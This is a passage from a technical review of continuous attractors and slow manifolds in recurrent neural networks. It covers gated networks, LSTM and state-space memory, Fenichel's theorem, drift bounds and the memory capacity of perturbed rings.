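Without gates, a large random network of this kind is chaotic at every gain above 1. Freezing half the units can let the other half come to rest, for two reasons. It removes about half of the changing input that each active unit would otherwise receive. The constant input β also pushes many of the active units towards the flat ends of the tanh curve, where a change in a unit's state hardly alters its output. In a large network, the active units are stable if the fraction of units that are active, multiplied by the average squared slope of their output function, is below 1. With half the units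 active, the average squared slope must be below 2. The slope never exceeds the gain g, so losing half the feedback is enough for gains below √2. At higher gains, β must also flatten the slopes, and Can and Krishnamurthy calculate that it typically does so enough up to a gain of about 3.27. Above that, half the units are still frozen at any moment, but the rest never settle, their activity keeps flipping gates, and the network is chaotic.

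Between 1 and 3.27, then, the whole network comes to rest on a continuum. If someone shifts the state of one frozen unit by too little to flip any gate, that unit stays at its new value. The active units receive a slightly different β and settle at a slightly different point, so the shifted network is also at rest. The continuum has as many dimensions as there are frozen units.

Each frozen unit's equation reduces to 0 = 0, which leaves fewer conditions than unknowns. A small change to the weights moves the boundaries where gates flip and the points where active units settle, but there are still fewer conditions than unknowns because a closed gate still multiplies its unit's velocity by zero.

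The design tolerates large errors if they are independent. Giving every weight in J a random error with a standard deviation δ times that of the weights has the same effect as raising the gain from g to g√(1 + δ²). (The paper gives g(1 + δ²), but rescaling the equation yields the square root.) Errors of 10% raise the gain by half a percent. A network with a gain of 2 would leave the permitted range only if the errors were about 1.3 times as large as the weights. Can and Krishnamurthy also tried a variant with 500 units, making J largely symmetric, then largely antisymmetric, and then letting each gate depend only on its own unit. In every case the nonzero eigenvalues stayed on the stable side.

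Errors that all the weights share are more dangerous. Adding a matrix of the form uuᵀ to J changes the weight between units i and j by uᵢuⱼ. This can push an eigenvalue of the active units above zero and make the continuum repel nearby states. Learning can produce such changes. The learning rule of a Hopfield network, for example, adds a matrix of this form for each pattern it stores.

The continuum is also poorly suited to storing one angle, because its fixed points do not form a ring in either version of the model. In the basic version, a network of N units has a continuum of about N/2 dimensions, so it corrects errors in only about half of the possible directions and preserves noise in the rest. The continuum consists of separate sheets, one for each stable combination of frozen and active units, and a strong enough push moves the state to another sheet. The variant amplifies the output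 of the frozen units when active units outnumber them. This permits continua of lower dimension and works with as few as about 20 units, close to the number of neurons in the fly's compass.

#### When the gate is smooth

The exact continuum depends on gates that close completely. For any finite α, σ is positive for every input, so a unit's velocity is zero only if the expression in the brackets is zero. However steep the gates are, the network therefore has the same fixed points as it would without them, and for typical weights these are isolated.

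The fixed points that remain don't make good memories. *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs* (2020) analyses gated recurrent units (GRUs) with random weights, which are common trainable networks with a similar gate. It concludes that every nonzero fixed point the theory predicts is unstable, and that some become marginally stable only in the limit of an infinitely steep gate.

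A steep gate still slows the state greatly when the gate's input is well below zero. With α = 50, a unit whose gate receives an input of −0.2 moves about 22,000 times more slowly than it would with the gate fully open, but a unit whose gate input is −0.02 moves at 27% of full speed. In Can and Krishnamurthy's simulation of 1,000 units with α = 50 and a gain of 2, activity changed over times many orders of magnitude longer than a unit's own time constant. The same network at a gain of 4 was chaotic and fast, so steep gates alone do not guarantee slow activity.

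*Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (2020) studies a related model, in which the permitted gains run from 2 to about 6.2, and describes its state as "technically unstable". The network integrates its input for a limited time before the instability erases the memory. The largest local growth rate falls exponentially as the gates get steeper, but the memory may not improve as fast, because gates eventually flip as the state wanders. Using a simple diffusion argument, Can and Krishnamurthy estimate that the time this takes grows only as the square of the steepness, α², so gates ten times as steep would make the memory last a hundred times as long. Frozen stabilisation therefore removes the need to tune the weights, but an exact memory still needs a hard threshold, which is easy to implement in software but hard to find in a cell.

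### Building in an eigenvalue of 1

Machine-learning researchers met the same difficulty when training recurrent networks. Training requires calculating how an early state affected a late error, and this effect is a product of Jacobians, one per time step. If their eigenvalues are well below 1, the product shrinks towards zero, and both the memory and the training signal vanish. One remedy is to write the network's equations so that some eigenvalues start at 1 or stay close to it.

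The best-known example is the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network whose units each contain a memory cell c:

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜc̃ₜ

The forget gate f sets how much of the old value the cell keeps, and the input gate i sets how much of a new candidate value c̃ it adds. If f is 1 and i is 0, the cell copies its value from step to step, and every value is a fixed point. Each gate is a sigmoid function of a weighted sum a, for example f = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), so in exact arithmetic neither gate reaches 0 or 1. The weighted sums also depend on the network's current output, so a stored value can alter its own gates.

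The sigmoid makes the tuning much easier without removing the need for it. With the input gate closed and f constant, the memory's time constant is approximately e^a steps, or about 150 steps at a = 5 and 22,000 at a = 10. An error of 0.1 in a changes the time constant by about 10%, whether the memory lasts ten steps or ten thousand. For a bare feedback weight w, the permitted error shrinks in proportion to the length of the memory. And since f can't exceed 1, no error in a makes the stored value grow exponentially. (In 32-bit arithmetic, f even rounds to exactly 1 once a passes about 17.)

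Linear recurrent networks and state-space models, which process long sequences with a linear update of the state, often use a similar method. Each channel of the state has its own decay factor, which in many of these models is e^(−Δa), with Δ and a positive. The factor therefore always lies between 0 and 1, which rules out growth but also exact memory, since that would require Δa = 0. If Δa is 0.001, the time constant is 1,000 steps, and a 10% error in Δa changes it by about 10%.

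Schmidt, Koppe and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying nonlinear dynamical systems with multiple time scales and long-range dependencies*, wanted long memories in a network without gates, because its fixed points are then much easier to calculate. Their network is piecewise linear:

zₜ = Azₜ₋₁ + W max(0, zₜ₋₁) + Csₜ + h

Here A is a diagonal matrix with one coefficient per unit, W connects different units, C carries the input s, and h is a list of biases. A unit copies its own value unchanged if its coefficient in A is 1 and its bias and incoming weights are 0. For some of the units, often half, Schmidt and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss:

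penalty = k·[Σ(Aᵢᵢ − 1)² + ΣWᵢⱼ² + Σhᵢ²]

The sums run over the chosen units and everything that feeds into them. Training pulls these units towards pure copying and leaves the others available for computation. The penalty enforces an exact continuum only if its strength k is infinite. At finite k, training moves the chosen units slightly away from pure copying whenever this reduces the error on the task.

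Schmidt and colleagues had reasons for not imposing the copying outright. If a network only starts with identity weights, training can quickly undo them. Other designs constrain the recurrent weights to an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of every vector. All eigenvalues of such a matrix have magnitude 1, so in a linear network noise persists as long as the memory does. Some of these eigenvalues can be complex, which makes the state rotate instead of staying still. Schmidt and colleagues object that the constraint rules out chaos and multiple coexisting attractors, both of which a model of a natural system may need.

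A penalised network of 40 units did better on three standard tests of long memory than an LSTM with the same number of units, an identity-initialised network and an orthogonal one. One test was the addition problem, in which the network must add two marked numbers from a long sequence. In networks trained to imitate a bursting neuron, the largest eigenvalues at the fixed points clustered more closely around 1 as the penalty grew stronger. An ordinary penalty, which pulls weights towards zero, had no such effect. This is good evidence that the method tunes eigenvalues, but like Seung's eigenvalues for the network of handwritten digits, it doesn't show that the fixed points form a continuum.

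Schmidt and colleagues say that a slightly detuned network loses its memory slowly, which they consider useful because many natural processes are slow but not endless. *Tractable Dendritic RNNs for Reconstructing Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2022) gives an example from the same bursting-neuron problem. The largest coefficient in A was 0.9987 in a network trained with the penalty and 0.6951 in one trained without it. Ignoring the connections between units, these correspond to time constants of about 770 steps and less than 3 steps. The comparison rests on one network of each kind. Researchers still use the penalty. *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) shows that at infinite strength it puts an identity block into the Jacobian, so training signals pass through the penalized units without growing or shrinking.

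The penalty corrects errors only during training. If a coefficient changes from 1 to 0.99 afterwards, the unit's time constant drops to about 100 steps. A circuit whose weights keep fluctuating would therefore need continual correction.

### Bistable units and homeostatic scaling

Two older proposals from neuroscience start from imperfect neurons and synapses. In the first, Koulakov and colleagues gave up the continuum and built an integrator from bistable units. Each unit switches on when its input rises above one threshold and off when its input falls below a second, lower threshold. Between the two thresholds, the unit keeps its current state, a property called hysteresis.

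A simplified version shows why this helps. Suppose there are 100 units, and each unit that is on adds 1 to the input of all of them. Unit number k switches on when its input exceeds k − ½ + b and off when its input drops below k − ½ − b. The stored value is n, the number of units that are on. With perfect weights the feedback is n, which lies within the range where units 1 to n stay on and the others stay off. If all the weights are wrong by a fraction ε, the feedback is (1 + ε)n instead, and the network still holds n as long as

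|ε|n < b + ½

With b = 2, the bistable network holds every value from 0 to 100 for weight errors of up to 2.5%. A single self-exciting unit with an error that large would lose its value within seconds, but without noise this network holds its value indefinitely.

Hysteresis makes the network less sensitive to small inputs. To switch on the next unit, an input must exceed b + ½, which is 2.5 in the example, and anything weaker has no lasting effect. The same threshold sets the total feedback error that the network can tolerate, so wider hysteresis increases both the tolerance and the dead zone. Mistuned weights also make the dead zone asymmetric. If the weights are 1% too strong, then near n = 100 an input of about 1.5 is enough to raise the stored value, but lowering it takes 3.5. The network has 101 isolated, structurally stable fixed points. That may be good enough for eye position if the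 steps between them are small and the velocity commands are strong.

The second proposal is to continually adjust the weights towards values that give a continuum. In a ring network whose neurons are not identical, the bump of activity drifts towards the neurons that are most easily excited. Renart and colleagues (2003) proposed correcting this with homeostatic scaling. Each neuron scales all its incoming excitatory synapses by the same factor, weakening them if its long-term average activity is above a target and strengthening them if it is below. The neurons that attracted the bump therefore gradually attract it less, and no neuron needs information about the rest of the ring.

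This kind of repair can reduce the unevenness of the ring without making it exactly level, because each neuron adjusts only a single factor and equal average activity does not guarantee zero velocity at every angle. The scaling must also take much longer than a memory lasts, or it will weaken the neurons that are holding a value. The averages are reliable only if the network visits all angles about equally often. If an animal faced north most of the day, its north-preferring neurons would have a high average, and scaling would weaken them even if they had been correctly tuned. In the conference abstract *Nonlinear Manifolds Underlie Robust Representations of Continuous Variables in Recurrent Networks*, Lai (2025) cites Renart's paper among others and still calls the robust realisation of a continuum of attractor states a long-standing problem.

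## What remains after the change: the slow manifold

Most networks have neither an exact symmetry nor gates that close completely, so a small change to their weights typically leaves only isolated fixed points, or none, although the memory still fades slowly. In the two-unit network, raising one bias by 0.01 removes every fixed point between the ends, but the state still settles onto a straight line, x₁ + x₂ = 1.005, and drifts slowly along it. A theorem that Neil Fenichel proved in 1971 shows that, under a few conditions, a small change that destroys the fixed points of a continuous attractor only slightly displaces the curve or surface they formed.

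### Motion across the continuum and motion along it

Ságodi and colleagues write the changed flow as f(x) + εp(x), where the largest speed of p is 1, so that ε measures the size of the change. Near the continuum, two sets of coordinates describe the state. The coordinates y give the position along the continuum (a single number for a line or ring), and z covers the remaining directions. All states that would have settled at the same point of the original continuum share the same y. In these coordinates the flow becomes:

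dy/dt = εg(y, z, ε)

dz/dt = h(y, z, ε)

Without the change, ε is 0. The stored value y then stays constant, while z moves to the continuum, where h(y, z, 0) = 0. With a small ε, z still settles within a few of the network's own time constants, but y needs a time of order 1/ε to move appreciably. One can therefore treat y as frozen while z settles at some value c(y), and then insert this value into the first equation:

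dy/dt ≈ εg(y, c(y), 0)

This procedure, called *fast-slow decomposition*, reduces a network of any size to an equation for the stored value alone. It assumes that z keeps up with y and that the settled states form one smooth curve or surface. Fenichel's theorem justifies both assumptions.

### Fenichel's theorem

An *invariant manifold* is a smooth curve or surface of states such that any trajectory starting on it stays on it. A continuous attractor is the special case in which every state on the manifold is a fixed point. An attracting invariant manifold is *normally hyperbolic* if motion towards it is uniformly faster than any expansion or contraction along it. On a continuous attractor, displacements along the manifold neither grow nor shrink, so the condition only requires the eigenvalues for the other directions to have real parts below some fixed negative number at every point.

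*Persistence of noncompact normally hyperbolic invariant manifolds in bounded geometry* (Eldering, 2012) introduces these manifolds as a generalisation of ordinary fixed points. A fixed point whose Jacobian has no eigenvalue with zero real part survives a small change to the flow, although it may move slightly. Fenichel's theorem extends this result to a whole manifold, which may move and bend slightly but keeps its topology (a ring remains a ring) and still attracts nearby states.

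*Weakly Normally Hyperbolic Invariant Tori* (2026) gives an exact statement. Suppose that a flow F has a compact invariant manifold M, and that the attraction across M exceeds r times any contraction along it, for some r of at least 1. Let G be another flow with r continuous derivatives. If the velocities and first derivatives of G are close enough to those of F, then:

1. G has a compact invariant manifold M_G with r continuous derivatives;
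2. a smooth map with a smooth inverse turns M into M_G;
3. M_G approaches M, in both position and direction, as G approaches F.

The theorem only requires comparing the rates separately for each trajectory on the manifold, which is a weaker condition than a single bound for all of them. For a continuous attractor, Ságodi and colleagues use Jones's version of the theorem, which also guarantees that the new manifold lies within a distance proportional to ε of the old one.

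The theorem applies to the manifold as a whole and allows any sufficiently slow motion on it, so the individual fixed points need not survive. The result is a *slow manifold*, an attracting invariant manifold along which the state moves slowly. Deterministic motion along it is called *drift*. If the slow manifold has the same shape as the stored variable, Ságodi and colleagues call it an *approximate continuous attractor*.

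A state away from the slow manifold still has a definite stored value. As Eldering explains, a *fibre* passes through each point of the manifold, consisting of the states whose trajectories converge to that point's trajectory. In a perfectly circular ring attractor, the fibres are rays from the centre, so a purely radial error doesn't change the stored angle. After a small change to the dynamics, the fibres bend slightly and error correction continues much as before.

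### A ring with a constant push

The simplest complete example is a ring in a plane with a constant push along the first axis, such as a bias might supply:

dx/dt = x(1 − |x|²) + (ε, 0)

Without the push, every point at distance 1 from the origin is a fixed point. In terms of the distance r and the angle θ, the full flow is:

dr/dt = r(1 − r²) + ε cos θ

dθ/dt = −(ε/r) sin θ

The decomposition now takes three steps.

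1. Write r = 1 + ρ. For small ρ, the first equation becomes dρ/dt ≈ −2ρ + ε cos θ.
2. The angle changes at a rate of order ε, so ρ has time to settle at (ε/2)cos θ. The new ring is therefore r = 1 + (ε/2)cos θ, to first order in ε.
3. On this ring r is close to 1, so the angle obeys dθ/dt = −ε sin θ, again to first order.

To this accuracy, the new ring is a circle of the same size whose centre has moved by ε/2 in the direction of the push. The angular velocity along it is zero at only two points, a stable point at 0 degrees and a saddle at 180 degrees. Every other stored angle drifts towards 0 degrees.

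With ε = 0.01, the ring moves by only 0.005. A radial error decays with a time constant of about 0.5, while near the stable point an error along the ring decays with a time constant of about 100, which is 200 times as long. A stored angle of 90 degrees drifts by less than 6 degrees in the first ten time units, which is twenty times the radial time constant.

The ring moves a distance roughly equal to the size of the push across it divided by the rate of attraction. Doubling that rate would halve the distance but leave the drift along the ring almost unchanged.

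### Conditions, and what happens without them

#### A small enough change

Fenichel's theorem guarantees a slow manifold for every sufficiently small change, but gives no general limit on how large the change can be. *An Invariant Manifold Theory for ODEs and Its Applications* (2009) identifies this as a limitation of the theorem. For the pushed ring, the limit is easy to calculate. The original flow also has a repelling fixed point at the centre of the ring. As the push grows, this point moves left and the saddle moves right. They meet at (−0.577, 0) and disappear when ε reaches 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. At that point, the attraction across the ring at the saddle has fallen to zero. For a stronger push, all states flow to the one remaining fixed point, and there is no invariant ring.

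Ságodi and colleagues report that in low-rank networks with very few units, and therefore large sampling errors, the ring disappears and only the plane that contained it persists as a slow manifold.

#### A gap between the rates

To see why attraction must be faster than motion along the manifold, consider a stable fixed point on an invariant ring. Suppose that displacements across the ring decay at rate a and displacements along it at rate b. Nearby trajectories then follow curves of the form

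z = C|y|^(a/b)

where y is the distance along the ring, z is the distance across it, and C differs from curve to curve. If a = 200b, these curves are extremely flat near the fixed point, and two of them arriving from opposite sides join smoothly. If a = b/2, they have the form z = C√|y| and meet in a sharp spike. The original ring may have C = 0 on both sides, but a small change elsewhere on the ring can make C nonzero, and the ring is then no longer a smooth curve. Even when a exceeds b, a/b limits how many derivatives the ring is guaranteed to have.

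The condition is also necessary. Ricardo Mañé proved that an invariant manifold survives all small changes as a smooth manifold only if it is normally hyperbolic, a result stated in *Regularity and persistence in non-Weinstein Liouville geometry via hyperbolic dynamics* (2024). In a trained network, one can check the gap by comparing eigenvalues. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) compares them at the fixed points of a network trained on context-dependent decisions, to support the claim that the network's one-dimensional slow manifold persists across the inputs used in the task.

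#### A bounded continuum

A compact manifold is bounded and includes its edges, if it has any. The line attractor of a linear network is not compact, because it runs to infinity. A change V in the weights adds a velocity Vx, which grows with distance from the origin, so no change that adds a velocity along the line is small everywhere on it. The attraction may also fade along an infinite line. Suppose that

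dz/dt = −z/(1 + y²)

so that states return more slowly the further out they are. A constant push ε across the line displaces it by ε(1 + y²). For ε = 0.001, this is about 0.1 at y = 10, but 10 at y = 100. Eldering showed that a noncompact manifold still persists if suitable uniform bounds replace compactness. These cover the flow, the manifold and their derivatives, along with the curvature of the surrounding space.

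A bounded line is compact but has ends, so the version of the theorem that applies to it guarantees only *local* invariance. A trajectory can leave the slow manifold through an end, but not through its sides. A ring is the simplest case because it has no ends.

#### A smooth flow

Many artificial networks use the rectifier max(0, x), or ReLU. Fenichel's theorem doesn't cover them because their flows have no derivative where a unit switches on or off. For continuous, piecewise-linear flows, Ságodi and colleagues rely on a separate result that requires the manifold to attract globally, as the two-unit line does. *Dimension reduction for slow-fast, piecewise-smooth, continuous systems of ODEs* (2018) treats the broader piecewise-smooth case. In the six-neuron fly-compass model, even the original continuum is a hexagon, which isn't smooth at its corners. Ságodi and colleagues found numerically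 that a slow ring survived their changes to the model's weights, but this doesn't follow from Fenichel's theorem.

Artificial networks usually update in discrete steps, and Eldering notes that the theory takes almost the same form for update maps as for flows. The usual version, as in *A geometrical proof of the persistence of normally hyperbolic submanifolds* (2011), assumes that the map has a smooth inverse. A trained network's update may lack one, since it can send two different states to the same next state. Bates, Lu and Zeng extended the theory to flows that run only forwards in time, so invertibility is not always essential, but each network still has to be checked individually.

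### The possible flows on a perturbed ring

The earlier argument that a changed ring attractor has either alternating stable points and saddles or a limit cycle relied on the state staying on a ring. Fenichel's theorem justifies this assumption, and the rest follows because the ring is one-dimensional.

The ring still attracts states from the other directions, so any fixed point that repels states along the ring is a saddle. A trajectory on the ring can't leave it or pass through a fixed point, so states on the arcs between fixed points move from each saddle to its stable neighbours. The ring consists of these arcs and the fixed points.

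If the velocity is never zero, the state returns to its starting angle after a time of order 1/ε and repeats the circuit forever. Neither chaos nor a second limit cycle can occur on the same ring. In discrete time, the state moves around the ring in small steps and may never return to exactly the same angle.

Two-dimensional slow manifolds allow more kinds of flow than one-dimensional ones. Ságodi and colleagues note that fixed points and limit cycles can coexist on them. The shape of the surface still restricts the flow. Every continuous flow on a sphere has at least one fixed point, while a flow on a torus may have none.

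### Slow points and ghosts

Researchers often search a network for *slow points*, states where the flow is very small but not necessarily zero. Finding many of them doesn't establish a slow manifold, because a patch of slow points surrounds every fixed point. In the plane with dx/dt = −x, every state within 0.01 of the origin moves at a speed below 0.01, yet the only value this system retains is zero. Researchers must also show that trajectories on the set of slow points stay there and that nearby states return to it.

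Ságodi and colleagues look for slow manifolds by simulating trajectories and keeping the parts where the speed falls below a threshold. They warn that if the fast and slow rates are too similar, this method can misclassify a transient as part of an invariant manifold. They argue that this did not affect their trained networks, because injecting noise into the state during training separates the two rates.

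A slow region can also remain where two fixed points have merged and disappeared. In the standard example, dx/dt = μ + x², there is a stable and an unstable fixed point when μ is negative, and they merge at μ = 0. When μ is just above zero, there is no fixed point, but the speed at x = 0 is only μ. A state takes about π/√μ time units to pass through, which is 314 time units for μ = 0.0001. *Ghost states underlying spatial and temporal patterns* (2024) calls this slow region a "ghost" and identifies it by a nonzero minimum, which in this example is the minimum speed.

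Ságodi and colleagues also use the word "ghost", but for the slow manifold itself, which can be confusing. A slow manifold is invariant, so trajectories on it don't leave it, except perhaps at its ends. *Nullclines, Subnullclines and the Asymptotic and Transient Attractors in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2026) describes the ghost left by a pair of fixed points as an area that holds trajectories for a while, and explicitly not as a point or manifold. *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems* (2026) also treats ghosts and Fenichel's slow manifolds as separate causes of long transients.

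Both can occur on one ring. Adding a weak rotation to the pushed ring gives

dθ/dt = ε(k − sin θ)

to first order. At k = 0.99, there is a stable point at 82 degrees and a saddle at 98 degrees. They merge at k = 1, and at k = 1.01 the ring is a limit cycle. The state then spends about 84% of each circuit within 30 degrees of the place where the two points vanished. That stretch contains a ghost in the narrower sense, while the ring around which the state travels is a slow manifold before and after the merger.

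### From a slow manifold back to a continuum

Fenichel's theorem starts from a continuous attractor and gives a slow manifold, and Proposition 1 of Ságodi and colleagues does the reverse. The *maximum drift speed* s is the largest speed of the flow anywhere on the slow manifold. If the manifold is compact, connected, attracting and normally hyperbolic, then some change to the flow, no larger than s at any state, turns the manifold into a continuous attractor.

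The proof constructs a change that cancels the drift.

1. Every state x close enough to the manifold has a unique nearest point π(x) on it.
2. Choose a smooth function ψ that is 1 on the manifold and falls to 0 a short distance w away.
3. Add p(x) = −ψ(x)·f(π(x)) to the flow.

On the manifold, π(x) = x and ψ = 1, so the new velocity is f(x) − f(x) = 0. Elsewhere the added speed is at most s. The attraction across the manifold survives because ψ is at its maximum there and f(π(x)) stays constant in the perpendicular directions. (The paper's formula for ψ gives 1/e on the manifold instead of 1, so it needs rescaling.)

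For the pushed ring, s equals ε to first order. Removing the push also requires a change of size ε, so the estimate here agrees with the known distance to the original ring attractor.

The maximum drift speed is a convenient measure of how close a network is to a continuous attractor. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) applies it to recurrent networks that must remember the location of a target. Networks with divisive normalisation, which scales each unit's activity by the activity of the others, had maximum drift speeds of about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴. These speeds depend on the units of state and time, so comparing them across networks requires a common scale.

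Proposition 1 is not an exact converse of Fenichel's theorem, because it bounds only the size of the added velocity, while Fenichel's theorem also requires the first derivatives of the change to be small. The added velocity falls from as much as s to 0 over the distance w, so its slope can be of order s/w or steeper. Ripples along the ring can also make the slope large. For example, dθ/dt = 0.001 sin 1000θ has a maximum drift speed of 0.001, but its slope reaches 1, half the rate at which the unit ring attracts nearby states. The proposition also concerns flows in general, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular network has weights that would produce the required change. Whether this kind of closeness justifies the name "continuous attractor" is a separate question.

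Ságodi and colleagues extend the result to manifolds with extra motion that the output ignores. For example, the state may circle quickly around a small loop while the loop's position on a larger ring stores an angle. Only motion that changes the stored angle counts towards s. Cancelling that motion leaves a continuum of limit cycles, one for each angle, instead of a continuum of fixed points.

### Discrete attractors that imitate a continuum for all time

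A small maximum drift speed keeps a stored value accurate for a while, but on the pushed ring every angle except 180 degrees eventually drifts to 0. A perturbed ring can be much more accurate in the long run if it has many closely spaced stable points, because each angle then drifts only to a nearby stable point. The bistable integrator of Koulakov and colleagues uses the same idea. Ságodi and Park (2026) turn it into a general theorem in their preprint *Universal Approximation Theorems for Dynamical Systems with Infinite-Time Horizon Guarantees*.

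Their networks are *neural ODEs*, flows in which a feedforward network computes the velocity from the state. The usual bounds on approximation error grow exponentially with time, so they give no useful guarantee over an infinite horizon. Ságodi and Park instead count the starting states from which the imitation ever goes badly wrong. Let φ(t, x₀) be the original trajectory from x₀ and φ̂(t, x₀) the imitation. For a tolerance η and a fraction δ, they require

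(1/vol X) ∫ 1[ sup |φ(t, x₀) − φ̂(t, x₀)| > η ] dx₀ < δ

where X is a bounded region of states, the integral runs over X, and the supremum covers all times t ≥ 0. The bracket counts 1 if the two trajectories are ever more than η apart and 0 otherwise. The left side is therefore the fraction of starting states for which the imitation fails at any time.

By the theorem, for any flow with a normally hyperbolic continuous attractor and any positive η and δ, some finite neural ODE meets this requirement. The target flow must also point inwards everywhere on the boundary of X, and its other long-term states must be well-behaved fixed points or limit cycles. The proof first replaces the target with a nearby flow whose slow manifold carries a dense grid of stable points separated by saddles. None of these points has an eigenvalue with zero real part, so the grid survives sufficiently small changes.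 A neural network can then approximate the velocities and first derivatives of this second flow closely enough to keep the whole grid. The proof divides the tolerance η equally among the displacement of the manifold, the distance to the nearest stable point, and the error that builds up as the state approaches the manifold.

Ságodi and Park cite the Kupka–Smale theorem for the existence of the grid, but that theorem guarantees only that some nearby flow has isolated, robust fixed points. It doesn't guarantee that they are close together, and the pushed ring has just one stable point. For a ring, adding the velocity −A sin nθ easily fills this gap in the proof, because it creates n equally spaced stable points for any positive A, however small. The network must then reproduce the flow with an error smaller than this ripple. The weights may need to be very accurate, but they can vary within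 a range of nonzero width, which an exact continuum typically doesn't allow.

#### The starting states that the guarantee excludes

The fraction δ allows for starting states near a boundary between basins of attraction, where a tiny difference in the flow can change the destination. Boundaries between neighbouring grid points matter little, because going to the wrong neighbour adds an error of only about one grid spacing. Boundaries between distant destinations cause larger errors. So does the repelling point at the centre of the unit ring, because trajectories leave it in every direction. A push of ε moves this point from the origin to about (−ε, 0). A state that starts halfway between the two positions goes to the left side of the ring without the push, but to the right side with it.

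These excluded states can account for most of the average error. Ságodi and Park show that the squared error, averaged over all time and all starting states, is at most η² + δD², where D is the diameter of the region. With η = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and D = 4, the bound is 0.1625, of which 0.16 comes from the excluded states. However, a low average error doesn't show that a network has the right attractors.

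The theorem also covers continua of limit cycles if all the cycles have the same period. The imitation must match that period exactly, or its phase will drift without limit. Almost any change to the weights alters the period, so oscillating memories again require fine-tuning. Ságodi and Park suggest that standard training should suffice for grids of fixed points, which avoid this problem. But they prove only that suitable neural ODEs exist, not that gradient descent finds them. The result also doesn't apply directly to a standard recurrent network with a fixed number of units, which may need extra dimensions to hold so many attractors.

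## How drift and noise limit the life of a memory

Fenichel's theorem guarantees that a slow manifold remains after a continuous attractor is slightly changed, but it doesn't give an estimate of how long a value stored there will last. The value moves through drift, whose direction depends only on the value's current position, and diffusion, which is random. A network can have a lot of one and little of the other, and a particular kind of drift is the best way to limit the effect of diffusion.

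### Three ways to lose a value by drift

Drift on a ring typically has one of three outcomes. If the ring has one stable point, every stored angle decays to it and the memory is eventually lost. If it has several, the network keeps a rounded version of the angle. If it has no fixed points, the state circles the ring forever.

In the last case the error grows steadily until it reaches 180 degrees. At a constant 0.001 radians per step, this takes about 3,100 steps, and the error returns to zero after about 6,300. A decoder can undo the rotation given the speed and the elapsed time, but any error in the speed accumulates. If the speed used is 1% too high, the decoded value is off by 3.6 degrees after one full turn and by 36 degrees after ten.

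### A bound for short delays

The maximum drift speed s limits all three kinds of failure. A state that never moves faster than s travels a distance of at most st in time t, so it ends up no further than st from where it started. This is true of every starting state and therefore of their average:

(1/vol M) ∫ |x(t, x₀) − x₀| dx₀ ≤ t·s

Here M is the slow manifold, vol M is its length or area, and the integral runs over all starting states x₀ on it. Ságodi and colleagues derive this bound, and the networks they trained satisfied it. If a task is scored on the average error over the whole delay instead of the error at the end, the bound is half as large.

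If the drift speed is at most s and a task tolerates an error of Δ, the memory lasts for at least Δ/s. For example, with a maximum drift speed of 0.001 radians per step and a tolerance of 5 degrees, the memory lasts for at least 87 steps.

The actual lifetime can be much longer, because the bound assumes that the state always moves at top speed. One short, fast stretch raises s for the whole ring, even if most stored values never pass through it. The bound also becomes uninformative at long delays. An angle can't be wrong by more than 180 degrees, and at 0.001 radians per step the bound exceeds that after 3,142 steps.

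### Rings with the same speed limit and different numbers of stable points

To see how much the bound leaves open, take a family of rings with drift

dθ/dt = −ε sin nθ

and ε = 0.001 radians per step. Each ring has n equally spaced stable points with a saddle halfway between neighbours. The maximum drift speed is ε for every n, so the bound after 256 steps is always 0.256 radians, or about 15 degrees. (Ságodi and colleagues trained their networks to integrate an angular velocity over 256 steps.)

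The equation has an exact solution:

tan(nθ/2) = tan(nθ₀/2)·exp(−nεt)

The mean errors in the table are the distances between θ and θ₀, averaged over all starting angles. In the long run, θ reaches the stable point in the middle of its basin. Each basin is 360/n degrees wide, so starting angles are between 0 and 180/n degrees from the stable point, and the long-run mean error is 90/n degrees.

| Stable points | Mean error after 50 steps | Mean error after 256 steps | Mean error in the long run | Memory capacity |
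|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8° | 9.3° | 90° | 0 bits |
| 4 | 1.8° | 8.8° | 22.5° | 2 bits |
| 16 | 1.8° | 5.2° | 5.6° | 4 bits |

After 50 steps the three rings are indistinguishable. After 256 steps the ring with 16 stable points has nearly finished drifting. The other two still perform almost equally well, although one will eventually lose all information about the angle and the other will retain which quarter of the circle it was in. Rings that perform equally well over a short delay can therefore differ greatly in what they retain in the long run, and a test no longer than the training delay may not reveal the difference.

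The last column uses a measure from Ságodi and colleagues. They ask how much the final resting point reveals about the original angle, assuming that all angles are equally likely. If bᵢ is the fraction of the ring in the basin of stable point i, then, measured in bits, the capacity is:

−Σ bᵢ log₂ bᵢ

For n equal basins this is log₂ n. (The final formula in the paper's supplement lacks the minus sign, and the supplement gives the capacity of N equal basins as N log N where it should be log N.)

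Capacity and error depend on the sizes of the basins as well as the number of stable points. If one of four basins covers 70% of the ring and the others 10% each, the capacity is about 1.4 bits, compared with 2 bits for equal basins. If every stable point is in the middle of its basin, the mean error is 90 degrees times the sum of the squared fractions, or about 47 degrees, more than twice the error for equal basins. The supplement also gives an upper bound of 2π/N for the error on a ring with N fixed points, counting saddles. This bound is right for equally spaced points, but in general the largest error is the widest gap between a saddle and a neighbouring stable point.

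### Errors along the memory direction and across it

Weight errors of the same size can cause very different rates of forgetting, depending on how they reach the stored value. Mo works this out for small errors near a fixed point of an exact continuous attractor. The simplest case has one displacement y along the continuum and one displacement z across it. In each step they become:

y′ = (1 + a)y + bz

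z′ = cy + ρz

With no errors, a, b and c are all 0, so y stays constant while z shrinks by the factor ρ. The number a is *direct* damage, which acts on the stored value itself. The numbers b and c describe *leakage* between the stored value and the direction across the continuum. The eigenvalue μ that governs the memory solves

(μ − 1 − a)(μ − ρ) = bc

With only direct damage, μ = 1 + a. With only leakage, μ is approximately 1 + bc/(1 − ρ), where b and c are both small. Leakage changes the rate of forgetting only if part of a displacement leaks out of the memory direction and then back in, so leakage in one direction has no effect on the rate. If ρ is well below 1, most of what leaks out decays before it can return.

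For ρ = 0.9, direct damage of a = −0.01 gives the memory a time constant of about 100 steps, while two-way leakage of the same size, with b = 0.01 and c = −0.01, gives about 1,000. Making the errors ten times smaller raises these time constants to about 1,000 and 100,000 steps, because the memory's decay rate is proportional to the size of the error for direct damage and to its square for two-way leakage.

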